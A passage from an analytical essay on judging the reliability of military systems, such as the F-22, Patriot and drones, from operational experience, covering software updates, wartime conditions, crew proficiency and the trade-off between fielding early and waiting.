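The squadron had previously taken its F-22s to Alaska (Johnson, 2007, *Raptors arrive at Kadena*), but a flight there from the mainland doesn't cross the date line. If the date line was the cause, no number of flight hours over the United States would have revealed the fault, which then affected the whole group at once. The failure also had little to do with difficulty, since crossing the line takes no special skill and no enemy was involved. Testers could have found the fault with a single simulated crossing if they had thought to try one.

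Total hours are a poor measure of experience. A more useful record would list the conditions a system has operated under, including its longest continuous run, its fastest target and every region where it has been used. Commanders could then see when an order would take the system outside those conditions.

### When old experience stops counting

The rule of three works only if the system and the way people use it stay the same. Strigini (2025) makes this point about Kalra and Paddock's calculation in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Military systems rarely stay the same for long. The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the 1991 conflict. If a system flies 3,000 missions without a failure but has six updates at equal intervals, the latest version has flown only about 430 of those missions. The upper bound on its failure rate is then 0.7% per mission instead of 0.1%.

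Starting again from zero after every update is too strict if the update changes only a small part of the system. A new map display shouldn't affect how often the engine fails. But ignoring updates is too generous, because a repair can introduce a new fault. A reasonable approach is to ask which causes of failure the change could affect, and restart the count for those:

| Change | Experience that mostly still counts | Experience to count again |
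|---|---|---|
| Update to the navigation software | Engine, airframe and radio | Navigation and every function that relies on it |
| Move from desert to Arctic | Software that doesn't depend on the surroundings | Batteries, sensors and image recognition |
| New enemy jammer | Breakdowns of hardware that has no link to the radio | Success rates for anything that uses radio or satellite signals |
| New crews | Faults in the machine itself | The share of errors that operators catch |

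Analysts can also give old missions less weight. If they count each of 3,000 earlier missions as a tenth of a mission and add 100 new ones, they have the equivalent of 400 missions and a bound of about 0.75%. The weight is a judgment, so they should show how the result changes with other weights.

An enemy countermeasure can make past experience misleading. The Excalibur shell's good record in Iraq and Afghanistan, for example, was no guide to how it would perform under Russian jamming. Armed forces therefore need to watch for a sudden run of failures and, when they see one, restart their count of operational experience even if they don't yet know the cause.

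### From peacetime to war

Peacetime operating hours are good evidence about failures that don't depend on the enemy. A motor that wears out after 500 hours in training will probably last about as long in war if crews treat it the same way, but often they won't. The Patriot's timing error was harmless on short runs and became dangerous when a real threat gave crews a reason to leave the system on for days.

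Crews can also spend many hours on watch and get very little practice at the part of the job that matters. After the 2003 shootdowns, the general in charge of Army air defence training described a Patriot crew's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". If that were literally true, a crew on watch around the clock for a year would get about six hours of experience with the dangerous part, and most days in peacetime don't include that minute.

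War provides that experience faster, but people can misread a short war. The Patriot's project manager said that it had succeeded against 70% of Iraqi Scuds in 1991, but GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that the two main documents behind this assessment didn't support it. The apparent success still encouraged the Army to trust the automatic mode. Hawley writes in the CNAS report *Patriot Wars* that the Army then reduced Patriot crews' training and experience level.

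A machine's total operating hours don't measure its current crew's experience, because operators take their experience with them when they leave. Hawley also reports that Patriot crews don't stay in hands-on roles long enough to become truly proficient. A system with 20 years of service may therefore go to war with crews who have one or two years of practice. Hawley argues that trust in an automated system should grow step by step from experience and always applies to a particular situation. By that standard, a crew that has learned to trust a Patriot against ballistic missiles still has to learn when to trust it around friendly aircraft.

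### Fielding early or waiting

If experience makes a system reliable, armed forces have a good reason to start using it early. Some faults, like the F-22's, may appear only in real use, and they appear sooner in a larger fleet. A Defense Science Board (2024) task force recommended that the Pentagon test continuously and extend testing into training and operations. CNAS argued in 2025 that test safety rules should take account of the lower risk to human life when a machine has no crew, which would make tests more efficient. Waiting also carries a risk, because a missile-defense battery with a known fault may still be better than none when missiles are falling on a city.

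War on the Rocks (2025) describes Pentagon leaders using fast-track contracts and AI tools to cut the time to acquire new systems from years to months, and notes that the military will need to trust those systems in combat. If a new version arrives every few months, each may be out of date before it has flown enough missions to show how reliable it is.

CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), by the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, is a well-known argument for caution. Danzig accepts that the United States has reasons to seek technological superiority, but argues that superiority isn't the same as security, because deterring attacks doesn't prevent accidents. He expects accidents from complex, opaque and novel technologies that interact with each other, and thinks nobody can reliably estimate the risk. He also expects these technologies to spread to countries with lower safety standards,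 so an accident in one country could affect the rest of the world.

Danzig's most important point for the timing of fielding is that restoring control after people have come to depend on a technology is extremely expensive and perhaps impossible. He uses the insecurity of digital networks as evidence. Designers should therefore build in ways to limit failures and recover from them at the start. He sees little and declining benefit in a human in the loop, and Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018) explains that by the time a decision reaches the operator, it is probably too late. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly argues that keeping humans in step with the machines becomes harder as armed forces commit to buying the machines.

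Danzig's summary gives no failure rates. His claim that nobody can reliably estimate the risks is too broad, because the Air Force can estimate the rate of common failures such as Reaper crashes. The claim is much stronger for rare disasters and for interactions between rival systems, where a short record can't rule out much.

Whether early use is worth the risk depends largely on how much harm each failure does. In the Duane example, the fleet went through 30 more failures to achieve the first 60% cut in its cumulative failure rate. If each failure destroys a $2,000 drone, the total cost is $60,000. No army would accept 30 failures that each killed the crew of a friendly aircraft. Early use also has little benefit if nobody records the failures or if engineers can't change the system afterwards.

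A compromise is to widen a system's use one condition at a time. A drone might first fly short distances over empty ground with a working link. After 300 missions without a failure, its failure rate there is probably below 1%, and commanders could allow it to fly in light jamming and start the count again. But an enemy may attack before the count is finished. A commander would then have to use the drone in conditions where it has no record, and an analyst could give him at most the upper bound on the failure rate for each condition and the number of missions it is based on.
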